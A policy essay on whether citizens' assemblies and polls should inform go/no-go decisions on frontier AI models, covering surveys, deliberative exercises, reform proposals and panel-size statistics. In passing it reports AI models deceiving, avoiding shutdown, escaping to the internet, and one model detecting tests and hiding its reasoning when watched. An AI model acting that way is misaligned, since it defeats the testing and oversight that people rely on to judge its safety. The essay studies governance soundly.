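Each of these decisions applied to a place that the authorities controlled. The Cambridge council could regulate every laboratory in the city, and the Austrian parliament could keep the country's only nuclear power station shut. But companies in more than one country train frontier models, so if one country refused, developers elsewhere could continue. A national refusal also gives little protection against dangers from abroad. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine reached Austria, and an AI catastrophe could spread much further.

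Frontier models also change faster than lay people have been able to deliberate. The Koreans needed three months, and Carson thought six months was too short in South Australia. A developer may release a new model in that time. In Cambridge and South Korea, a halt to the disputed work kept the question from changing while people considered it. A similar halt for frontier AI would need to cover every developer, or the companies that stopped would fall behind the others.

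The Koreans could also study a reactor design their regulator had already approved, and the Austrians could visit the building they were voting on. Before a training run, there is no finished model to inspect, and even the developer cannot be sure what the model will be able to do. The closest precedent is Cambridge, where the board judged a whole class of experiments by the containment they required rather than examining each new organism. Citizens could in principle judge a class of frontier models in the same way. But a P3 laboratory relied on physical barriers that an inspector could test, whereas in September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models reached the internet through a configuration error the company had missed.

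## What has the public said when asked about AI?

Polling companies have asked thousands of people what they think of AI, and universities, governments and AI companies have brought smaller groups together to discuss it for days at a time. Some polls have asked fairly directly whether companies should build advanced AI, though most people answered with little or no preparation. Participants in the group discussions had time and evidence, but they were asked other questions about AI. No country has put frontier AI to a national vote, as Austria did with the Zwentendorf nuclear plant.

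### How fast should AI develop?

Most polls on this subject come from the United States. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, asked Americans whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 63 per cent said too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC later asked a similar question, and 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

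The other answers differ more between the two surveys. In the Pew survey, 19 per cent thought the pace about right, 2 per cent too slow, and 16 per cent were not sure. In the AP-NORC poll, 27 per cent thought it about right and 8 per cent too slow, which leaves almost nobody undecided. Opinion may have shifted in the months between the surveys, but some people without a firm view may also choose "about right" when a pollster does not offer "not sure".

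In 2025 Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development, while 9 per cent preferred fewer rules and the fastest possible development. The sponsor had no obvious interest in this result, which makes it more credible. But 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and the question about rules did not mention the risk of losing that lead.

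Slowing AI down is much more popular than stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports on a September 2026 poll in which most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm humans, but very few wanted to end AI development. More people support a temporary halt aimed at the most powerful systems. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67 per cent favoured pausing work on systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place, while 16 per cent were opposed.

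Official surveys have mostly asked about the use of AI. In a Eurobarometer survey that the European Commission published in 2025, more than 60 per cent of respondents viewed the use of robots and AI at work positively, and 84 per cent thought it needed careful management. These answers don't show whether Europeans want anyone to build more capable models.

Americans who want AI to slow down may also doubt the institutions that could slow it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

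### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, released the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". More than 1,000 people had signed by that day, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*).

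FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is dated 27 March 2026. FLI must have launched the statement earlier, because *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) also covered it on 22 October 2025. The later date probably reflects a change to FLI's website.

The statement does not define "strong public buy-in" or specify which countries' people would count. The phrase could mean a favourable poll, a referendum or the approval of several national parliaments. "Buy-in" also suggests acceptance rather than legitimacy. The statement requires public support only for lifting the ban, though FLI would presumably reply that its poll already shows support for imposing one.

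FLI commissioned that poll from the consultancy Bryson Gillette, which questioned 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed the best human performance at almost all mental tasks. They also read that supporters expected great benefits and critics warned of serious risks, and then rated reasons for and against development.

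The main result for superhuman AI, 64 per cent, combines two opinions. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop it. The other 34 per cent or so would allow it once someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) includes both groups in its highlights. Hardin's press release mentions only the safety condition, which understates how many people rejected the technology altogether.

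FLI's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted development "as quickly as possible", including people who were undecided and about 11 per cent who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. So the same answers could produce a headline figure of 30, 64 or 95 per cent.

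Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, said that nobody building these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK", and that FLI had asked. FLI's survey covered 2,000 people in a single country, but its result on a pause is close to that of a poll unconnected to any campaign.

| Poll | Sponsor | Sample | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | The pace of AI | 63% too quick |
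| Los Angeles Times | Associated Press and NORC | US adults, published October 2026 | The pace of AI | 64% too fast |
| Vigers and Lall | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | US adults, 2025 | Safety rules or faster development | 80% for keeping the rules |
| CBS News | CBS News, with YouGov | 2,051 US adults, September 2026 | What should happen to AI development | Slow it, but don't stop it |
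| Verasight | Verasight, a polling company | 1,509 US adults, July to August 2025 | A temporary pause until regulations are stronger | 67% in favour |
| Bryson Gillette | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September to October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | 64% in favour |

### How far the wording moves the answer

Three questions about human extinction produced very different results. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 66 per cent called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. In a YouGov poll from March 2025, which FLI cites, 37 per cent were concerned that AI could end the human race. YouGov (2026) found that 22 per cent agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die.

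These answers are compatible, because someone can doubt that AI will kill everyone and still think the possibility is a good reason not to build it. But a campaigner could cite the first figure to show that two-thirds of the public takes extinction seriously, while a developer could cite the last to show that nearly four-fifths do not believe it will happen.

Answers to general questions about AI vary just as much. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two polls from 2025. The polling company Ipsos asked whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", and Americans were almost evenly split. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited, and 50 per cent were more concerned while 10 per cent were more excited. Second Raven repeated one of the polls with 500 adults,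 interviewed them about their answers, and found that they had different things in mind when they heard "AI". One person might think of a satnav and another of a robot army, so they are in effect answering different questions.

Support for a pause seems to depend less on wording. In April 2023 YouGov asked three groups of Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58 per cent in the group that heard no arguments, 61 per cent in the group that heard the case for a pause, and 60 per cent in the group that heard both sides. In a survey from about the same time that included a neutral option, 51 per cent supported a pause, twice the share who opposed it.

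But a person can support a pause and also support its opposite, because people often agree with whatever sounds reasonable when they don't have to choose. The Bryson Gillette poll asked people to judge several approaches to AI one at a time. Among respondents who worked in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52 per cent supported unrestricted development. Heavily regulated development must have had at least as much support, so at least 4 per cent backed both. In the whole sample, the three most popular approaches included regulating AI "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before release, and regulating it "like software".

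A poll is weak evidence that the public has consented to a risk or refused it. Respondents are judging AI in general or an imagined superintelligence, and their opinions can change before a developer finishes a model. Semafor reports, for example, that nearly four in ten Americans told Bentley University and Gallup that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. The polls do show that most Americans have not endorsed the current pace of development, so developers can't claim that the public is behind them.

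### Forty citizens in Lausanne

In November 2025 the Swiss technical university EPFL and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the national statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people, about a tenth of those contacted, completed a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and available to attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 of them in a weighted draw that balanced age, sex, education and political position.

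Figures from each stage show how volunteering skews a group. Critics of South Australia's nuclear jury suspected the same problem there but could not measure it. Among the people who answered the survey, 44 per cent had a university-level education and 11 per cent placed themselves on the political right. Among those who volunteered, 49 per cent had a university-level education and 7 per cent were on the right. The draw over-corrected for education, lowering the university-educated share to 38 per cent, and raised the right's share only to 8 per cent. It could not correct for the nine in ten people who never returned the questionnaire, some of whom may have felt they knew too little about AI.

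The survey respondents worried most about hacking and other malicious uses of AI, with 81 per cent very or extremely concerned. The chance of AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable came fourth out of six concerns, at 63 per cent. Seventy per cent wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly. Only 10 per cent trusted technology companies such as Google and OpenAI to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 57 per cent for universities.

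The assembly met over two weekends. It heard from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center; Olga Baranova of CH++, a science and technology policy organisation; and two members of the Swiss parliament. The participants chose their own subjects, identifying eight groups of issues and then reducing them to five: the role of the state, access and education, work, the origin of content, and responsible use. On the last day they voted on the final wording of 20 proposals. These included a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance.

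No proposal addressed whether anyone should build a frontier model. The participants came closest in their general message, which described AI as a "good servant, bad master" and called for limits on AI systems' capacity to make decisions on their own. Applied strictly, such limits could rule out some AI agents that developers now sell. But the participants also wanted lasting public funding for AI research and gave Apertus, a Swiss language model, as an example of what to support.

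The most common fears were about harms that people had read about or experienced, so it is not surprising that participants chose to discuss jobs, scams and copyright when the agenda was open. Their choice doesn't show that they thought catastrophe unlikely, because a group that picks its own subjects is unlikely to choose a question that takes days to explain. A government that wanted the public's view of catastrophic risk would have to ask about it specifically.

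The 39 participants who completed an exit survey reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before, and the change was statistically significant. This may not mean that people generally become less worried as they learn more, because the group was small and most of the evidence it heard came from people who work on AI or digital policy, including a professor at the centre that organised the event. The participants rated the organisers as highly neutral, but people who hear only one selection of experts cannot easily judge what others would have said.

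In the Bryson Gillette poll, by contrast, 72 per cent of those who scored highest on a test of knowledge about current AI opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 per cent of the lowest scorers. But some of the correct answers were alarming, such as that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so the test partly measured whether people had heard about the dangers. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge were more favourable to development than average. Together these results suggest that what people learn affects their opinion more than how much they learn, so an assembly's choice of witnesses could largely decide its verdict.

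### Panels in Belgium, Britain and Taiwan

While Belgium held the rotating presidency of the European Union's Council, its government invited 60 randomly chosen people to discuss how the EU should approach AI in the coming years. The panel met over three weekends between February and April 2024 and sent its conclusions to politicians preparing the EU's priorities. It met too late to shape the AI Act, because negotiators for Parliament and the member states had agreed on the law's main terms in December 2023.

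The UK's People's Panel on AI was more closely related to frontier AI but much smaller. In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of the most advanced models, mainly for governments, companies and researchers. Connected by Data, a campaign group, recruited 11 people by lot to follow the public events held around the summit that week. They made seven recommendations, including a global AI body with citizens among its members and a UK system of governance that gave citizens a central role in decisions. The government had not commissioned the panel and did not have to reply to it. Eleven people are too few to represent a country, but they can show what non-specialists ask for after several days of listening.

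Taiwan is the clearest case of a public deliberation on AI that preceded a law. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and brought together about 450 people online to discuss false information, including fraudulent advertisements that use AI to imitate celebrities. That summer the legislature passed a law requiring large online platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. Fraud was already a major public complaint, so politicians had other reasons to act, and the deliberation may only have helped them agree on the details.

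American governments and civic groups have since begun their own public consultations. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, lists a civic assembly in Snohomish, Washington, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI, and Engaged California, a state programme for online public discussion. He presents them as ways to inform policy with public opinion, which leaves the decision with officials.

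### When companies ask the questions

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab have run the largest deliberations on AI. Their 2023 forum on generative AI was an online deliberative poll in which about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Majorities accepted chatbots that remember earlier conversations or imitate human manners, as long as users know about it.

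People in five other countries, including India and Nigeria, discussed AI agents at a second forum in 2024. Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, writes that it has since grown into a cross-industry effort to ask people around the world how companies should design AI. Participants could influence a product's features, but the companies had already decided to make it.

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting the public's views. The company's sample questions included how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes and when it should give medical or legal advice. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for now. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people about its written rules for model behaviour, then chose which of the suggested changes to adopt.

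For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles that a developer uses to train a model's behaviour. Participants proposed principles online and voted on each other's suggestions, casting more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic merged duplicates, reworded the most popular principles to fit its training method, and trained a research model on them. About half the ideas overlapped with the constitution that its staff had written. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic later used one clause from the public constitution to train a model that it released.

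The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, argues that OpenAI's programme looked like "market research masquerading as a public good". It says that OpenAI asked how AI could improve democracy when it should have asked how to develop AI democratically, and that the experiments were unconnected to the company's decisions to release models. It also criticises Anthropic's exercise because some of the public's suggestions, such as "AI should be more convenient", were too vague to guide a model. It attributes this to the organisers giving participants too little background.

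The charge is partly unfair, because companies usually keep market research private, while Anthropic published its method and results, and Meta let Stanford publish the findings from its forums. Companies also rarely pay people in customer surveys to study a subject and argue about it. But commercial interest seems to be one motive, since Rose himself expects public participation to "ease anxiety, and boost adoption".

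More importantly, the companies risked little by asking the public. A majority against humanlike chatbots would have been inconvenient for Meta, but the company could have released one anyway. Nobody asked the participants whether Meta should train a larger model or OpenAI should stop. Cohen and Suzor's doubts about corporate deliberation apply here.

### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues have devised a scale, the Democracy Levels, for measuring how much power an exercise gives the public. They took the idea from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, which show how much of the driving has passed from the person to the machine. Their scale shows how much of a decision has passed from a "unilateral authority", such as a company or regulator, to a democratic process. Applied to the release of a new model, it would work like this:

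- **Level 0:** The developer decides alone.
- **Level 1:** The developer asks a group of citizens for their views, on a question it has chosen, and interprets the answer as it likes.
- **Level 2:** The citizens write a complete decision, such as a list of conditions for release. It takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance.
- **Level 3:** The citizens' decision is binding, as long as it is feasible and within the question put to them.
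- **Level 4:** A binding process starts automatically in specified circumstances, for example whenever the developer plans to deploy a new model.
- **Level 5:** Democratic bodies also decide when such processes happen and how they work, with checks and balances among them.

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Meta's Oversight Board is at level 4 when it rules on individual posts, because Meta has agreed to carry out those rulings, but at level 1 when it advises on policy. The scale's main limitation is that a company can reach a high level by giving power to people who do not represent the public, as Meta did with the board's appointed experts.

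Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of the process separately, asking whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can bind itself, and whether the wider public knows about the process and accepts it. They warn that giving binding power to a poor process could commit everyone to a bad decision. That would be a serious danger with a question as hard as catastrophic risk. It is a reason for a government to start at a low level, but a developer could also use it as an excuse to stay there.

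The paper places Anthropic's exercise and Meta's forums at level 1, the second-lowest level. Two of its authors work for Meta, but the rating does not favor the company. The other exercises are at level 1 or below by the same definitions.

| Exercise | Participants | Who chose the subject | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | 40, for four days | A university chose AI, and the citizens chose the issues | 1 at most, since no authority asked for it |
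| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60, for three weekends | The Belgian government | 1 |
| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | 11, for several days | A campaign group | 1 at most, since no authority asked for it |
| Taiwan's online assembly, 2024 | About 450 | The digital ministry | 1 |
| Meta and Stanford's first AI forum, 2023 | About 1,500, online | Meta, with Stanford | 1 |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Ten teams, each with its own participants | OpenAI set the theme | 1 at most, since the projects tested methods |
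| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000, online | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 1 |

Some of these exercises could have reached a higher level without any change for the participants. Ovadya and colleagues point out that Anthropic's exercise would have reached level 2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it could reject them. A promise to adopt the result would have raised it to level 3. South Korea's deliberation on nuclear reactors was near level 3 because of the president's promise.

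Ovadya and colleagues take no firm position on which decisions should be democratic. They think the moral case is stronger if a decision burdens outsiders who cannot reasonably opt out, and if its effects are large enough to justify consulting people. One of their examples is a developer's decision on what safety thresholds a more capable model must meet before release. That is close to a go/no-go decision, and such a decision about a frontier model that might cause a catastrophe plainly meets these conditions.

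### Has anyone asked whether to build a frontier model?

None of the deliberative exercises described here asked participants whether a developer should train or release a particular frontier model, or whether a government should allow such models at all. The Bryson Gillette poll asked a version of the second question, but about superhuman AI in general and without deliberation. A smaller exercise may have asked one of these questions and gone unnoticed, because local assemblies often leave little public record, the American ones are recent, and companies that consult the public privately don't have to publish the results.

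The gap has some innocent explanations. Organisers want recommendations that somebody can carry out, and a Belgian or Swiss panel that voted to halt a model in California would have had nobody to send its decision to. In 2023, when several of these exercises took place, many people also thought the harms of chatbots already on sale were more pressing than the dangers of models not yet built. Companies also have a self-interested reason not to ask, since a public refusal would be awkward to ignore and expensive to follow.

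None of the exercises bound a developer or a government. Anthropic chose to use one clause from a public constitution, and Taiwan's legislature could have rejected the advertising law. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to find better ways of consulting the public, but it used none of their methods when it decided to stop and then restart its training runs in 2026.

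## Should a citizens' assembly help decide whether a frontier model is built?

Several proposals from 2026 would give citizens chosen by lot a larger part in governing frontier AI. Most would let citizens say how AI should behave or what it is for, but not whether a developer may build a particular model. The proposals also differ in whether anyone would have to act on what the citizens conclude.

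### The proposals

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want a global citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI. They start by asking why the leaders of AI developers keep racing despite agreeing that the race may be too fast. They compare the situation to Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. A party of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post. If one leaves to chase a hare, he gets a small meal and the stag escapes. All the hunters would prefer the stag, but one who doesn't trust the others to stay will settle for the hare.

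An example with invented numbers shows why trust matters. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If the other rival slows down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, so it beats racing only if *p* is above 75 per cent.

Landemore and Tang conclude that rivals need a way to verify each other's actions and a witness they all believe. Evaluators hired by the developers cannot reassure a foreign government, but an independent global assembly might.

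This works only if the numbers are roughly right. A government that values reaching superintelligence alone at 5 will race even if it is certain that its rival will slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness cannot solve it without penalties for racing. Some officials seem to see the contest this way. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes one at the US Federal Trade Commission as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely". An assembly also could not inspect a data centre, so its members would depend on engineers for the facts. A government that distrusts those engineers has little reason to trust the assembly.

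A worldwide process with in-person meetings would take years, so in August 2026 Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed three stages of increasing depth. AI companies would first use their chatbots, some of which have around a billion users a month, to ask people what AI should do and what it should never be allowed to do. The models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" within months. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, national and local assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, preferably convened by the United Nations, which could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

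The result would have roughly the force of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite but no court enforces. Landemore admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models are not neutral. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. The companies' role in the first stage is a bigger problem when the decision is whether to build a model. A developer that summarises millions of answers with its own model could soften the ones that threaten its business, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Landemore relies on the later stages, in which people argue with one another, to correct the draft.

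Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, would give citizens a narrower decision with stronger enforcement. A representative council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. It would choose three constitutions for AI models from drafts by developers, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. The federal government would buy only models that followed one of the three. Developers could refuse and forgo the contracts, though Frazier expects few would. The council would influence how a model behaves, but only after a company had decided to build it.

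The Citizens' Track, a campaign for public deliberation in international AI policy, asks for less power. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies wants the leaders of international AI meetings, including the 2027 summit in Geneva, to create "docking points" where they would hear and consider the conclusions of assemblies from around the world. University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) reports that the campaign published its white paper on 6 July, as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened.

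The campaign's supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly, according to Citizens' Track on AI. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hoped that the assembly would take up AI after an initial focus on climate. According to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026), it had completed its international sessions on climate and food security by March 2026. Some advocates of citizens' assemblies doubt that they should be global. DemocracyNext, for example, objects that no global public authority has the "teeth" to enforce a decision and prefers assemblies close to the communities that use AI.

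*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a blog post by Xiyue (2026), divides the work between citizens and experts more clearly than any of these proposals. Xiyue thinks assemblies are very well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values. They can also judge afterwards whether institutions acted properly. But Xiyue thinks they should not diagnose technical incidents, because that requires specialists, speed and sometimes secrecy. In an emergency, Xiyue would have officials act within limits that citizens helped to set beforehand.

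### Four roles in a go/no-go decision

Citizens could set the acceptable level of risk in advance, judge a whole class of models, review a single model when it crosses a threshold, or hold a veto. The table gives one possible arrangement for each.

| Role | Who convenes the members | What evidence they see | Time | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the acceptable risk | The legislature | Published estimates of danger and benefit, and the limits for other hazards | About six months, repeated every two years | The legislature votes on the limit and a regulator applies it |
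| Judge a class of models | A minister or an independent commission | Tests of existing models, developers' safety plans and critics' evidence | Three to six months | The minister decides and the legislature votes |
| Review one model | A regulator, whenever a model crosses the threshold | Confidential test results, incident reports and the evaluators' disagreements | Two to four weeks, with members already trained | The regulator follows the advice or publishes its reasons for rejecting it |
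| Hold a veto | A permanent body created by statute | The same as for a review | The same, with a fixed deadline | The developer must stop, and courts enforce the decision |

The most obvious gap for citizens to fill is how much risk is acceptable. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for extra caution but have no common benchmark. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, these are mostly capability thresholds, which often lack the safety margin that regulatory documents require. Such a threshold identifies a dangerous ability but does not specify how much danger is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers partly on whether they have asked the public or regulators what level of risk is acceptable. In one entry, the developer scores zero because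 the assessors found no evidence that it had asked.

A limit on the whole industry's risk would leave each model only a small share. Suppose an assembly accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and six developers each released two models a year. If the regulator divided the allowance equally, each model could carry a risk of about 1 in 120,000.

Judging a class of models resembles what the Cambridge board did for genetic research. A more recent parallel is Taiwan, where Tang says the government now holds an assembly for each category of AI risk, in which the people harmed by that category decide the "social licence" for such systems to enter the country. These assemblies give a say to those with most to lose, but their members are not a random sample, and they decide what may be used in Taiwan rather than what anyone may build. For frontier models, somebody would first have to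 define the class, and developers would have to pause work on it while citizens deliberated.

The release of OpenAI's Astra shows when a review of one model would be useful. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) says that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Good behaviour in a test was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Because the experts did not know, more expertise would not have settled what to do, but a panel could have decided whether that uncertainty was acceptable.

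A veto would give citizens the most power, but mistakes by the panel would also do the most damage. In the United States, Congress probably could not give a binding veto to people picked by lottery alone, because the Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officers who exercise significant federal authority. A department head might formally appoint whomever the lottery picked, but could then refuse someone.

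Advice is safer, but officials can ignore it. Before France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* reports that more than 60 per cent of the 149 proposals from its 150 members have become policy. But the government had weakened or dropped some of the members' main ideas, and in early 2021 they rated its use of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

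A US panel would need a statute that obliged somebody to respond to it, and the president could veto the bill. Wiblin suggests in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress could still make progress on AI through legislation it has to pass anyway. A duty to consult citizens might survive in such a bill more easily than a ban on models would.

### How large would the panel have to be?

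A random panel can reach the wrong answer by bad luck. Suppose that 55 per cent of the public would refuse a model after hearing and discussing the evidence, and 45 per cent would approve it. A panel of 150 will contain 67.5 supporters on average. The number varies from one draw to another, with a standard deviation of

√(150 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 6.1

Half the panel is 75 people, which is 7.5 more than the average, or about 1.23 standard deviations:

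7.5 ÷ 6.1 ≈ 1.23

In a normal distribution, a result at least that far above the average occurs about 11 per cent of the time. The exact binomial calculation also gives 11 per cent if a coin toss settles a tie, or 9.5 per cent if a tie counts as a refusal. With 1,000 members, the average is 450 and the standard deviation is 15.7. Approval then requires a result at least 3.2 standard deviations above the average, which happens about 0.07 per cent of the time.

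Requiring 60 per cent for approval changes these chances a great deal:

| Panel | Support needed to approve | Chance of approval if 45% of the informed public would approve | Chance of approval if 55% would approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Majority | 11% | 89% |
| 150 | 60% | 0.02% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | Majority | 0.07% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 60% | Practically nil | 0.08% |

With the 60 per cent rule, even a small panel almost never approves a model that the informed public would reject. But it also turns down most models that 55 per cent of the public would accept, and a larger panel rejects them more reliably. The rule therefore requires broader public support than a majority, as well as correcting for an unlucky draw of panel members. A government could defend that requirement when the harm would be irreversible, but patients waiting for a cure could fairly ask why approval needs more votes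 than rejection.

DemocracyNext's *AI governance* favours assemblies that look for agreement among a large majority. A panel of 150 drawn from a public split 55 to 45 would fail to reach a 60 per cent majority either way about 87 per cent of the time, so a law that required one would also need a rule for what happens without it.

The calculation assumes that members are a random sample and that each votes independently, as they would after a fair discussion. Real panels depart from both assumptions. If supporters of AI were more likely to volunteer, and this raised expected approval on the panel from 45 to 50 per cent, a majority vote would be equally likely to go either way, whether the panel had 150 members or a million.

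Members also hear the same witnesses, so an unusually persuasive expert, or a poor one, can shift the whole panel's support. If these shifts are random and typically five percentage points up or down, the chance of a mistaken approval rises to about 22 per cent with 150 members and 17 per cent with 1,000, and the larger panel loses most of its advantage.

Separate panels may help more than a single large one. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel citizen juries to oversee advanced AI. If two panels of 150 both had to approve a model, and each heard different witnesses, the chance of a mistaken approval would be 22 per cent squared, or just under 5 per cent. Good models would again be rejected more often.

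Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects software that summarises discussions to let tens of thousands of people deliberate while talking in small groups. Having that many members could almost eliminate the effect of chance in who is selected, but the software might bias all the groups in the same way. Participants in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* workshop thought AI might help assemblies more by improving members' deliberation than by adding members.

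### Can citizens set a limit without knowing the danger?

Critics of lay panels often say that ordinary people can't understand the technology. This objection counts against some roles for a panel more than others. It is plainly right for some factual questions, such as whether a model can design a pathogen, because a vote among laypeople would be a poor way to answer them. It is weaker when the question is about values, such as how large a chance of catastrophe is worth taking for faster medical research.

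The distinction suggests that citizens could set a limit on acceptable risk and leave experts to estimate the actual risk. This works up to a point. Before knowing how dangerous a particular operation is, a person can decide never to accept more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in one. An assembly could likewise choose a limit for AI while experts still disagree about the danger.

Applying the limit is much harder. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 and three independent teams put a model's risk at 1 in a million, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 20. The model passes on the middle estimate but fails on the average, about 1 in 60, and on the highest estimate. The limit can't be applied until somebody decides which of these figures to use. That decision is partly about how cautious to be, so citizens could make it when they choose the limit. They could also decide that a developer must prove its model safe, rather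 than leave critics to prove it dangerous.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that failures happen less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without one. Nobody can check compliance that way when the failure might be a catastrophe, so a regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the model can copy itself to other computers or whether its safeguards survive attack. Before voting, the members would need to know that their limit would amount to a ban if they demanded stronger proof than anyone could provide.

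The facts also affect what limit is reasonable. People might accept more danger from a technology that will probably cure most cancers than from one that will mainly write advertisements. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible may vote for a strict limit because she expects it never to stop a model, and then object when it does. An assembly can deal with some of this by giving conditional answers, such as a higher limit if independent experts expect major medical benefits within ten years and a lower one if they do not.

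Citizens don't need an agreed probability of harm to set a limit on risk, but the limit would settle very little unless they also decided how much proof to demand, how to treat disagreement among experts, and which benefits could justify more risk. They could decide all of this without judging for themselves whether a particular safety test was sound.

### Speed and secrecy

Developers release models every few months, while the French convention met over seven weekends. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that panels can still reconvene quickly enough to keep up. This is plausible for members who already know the subject, but Frazier's three-month briefing suggests that learning it takes about that long. A government could train a pool of 1,000 people for two-year terms and draw 150 of them whenever a model crossed a threshold.

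No citizens' panel could handle an emergency, when OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. But legislators have had years to ask citizens how much danger they accept, and a limit on that danger would outlast any particular model. The need for speed is a good reason not to give citizens every decision, but a weak reason not to let them set that limit first.

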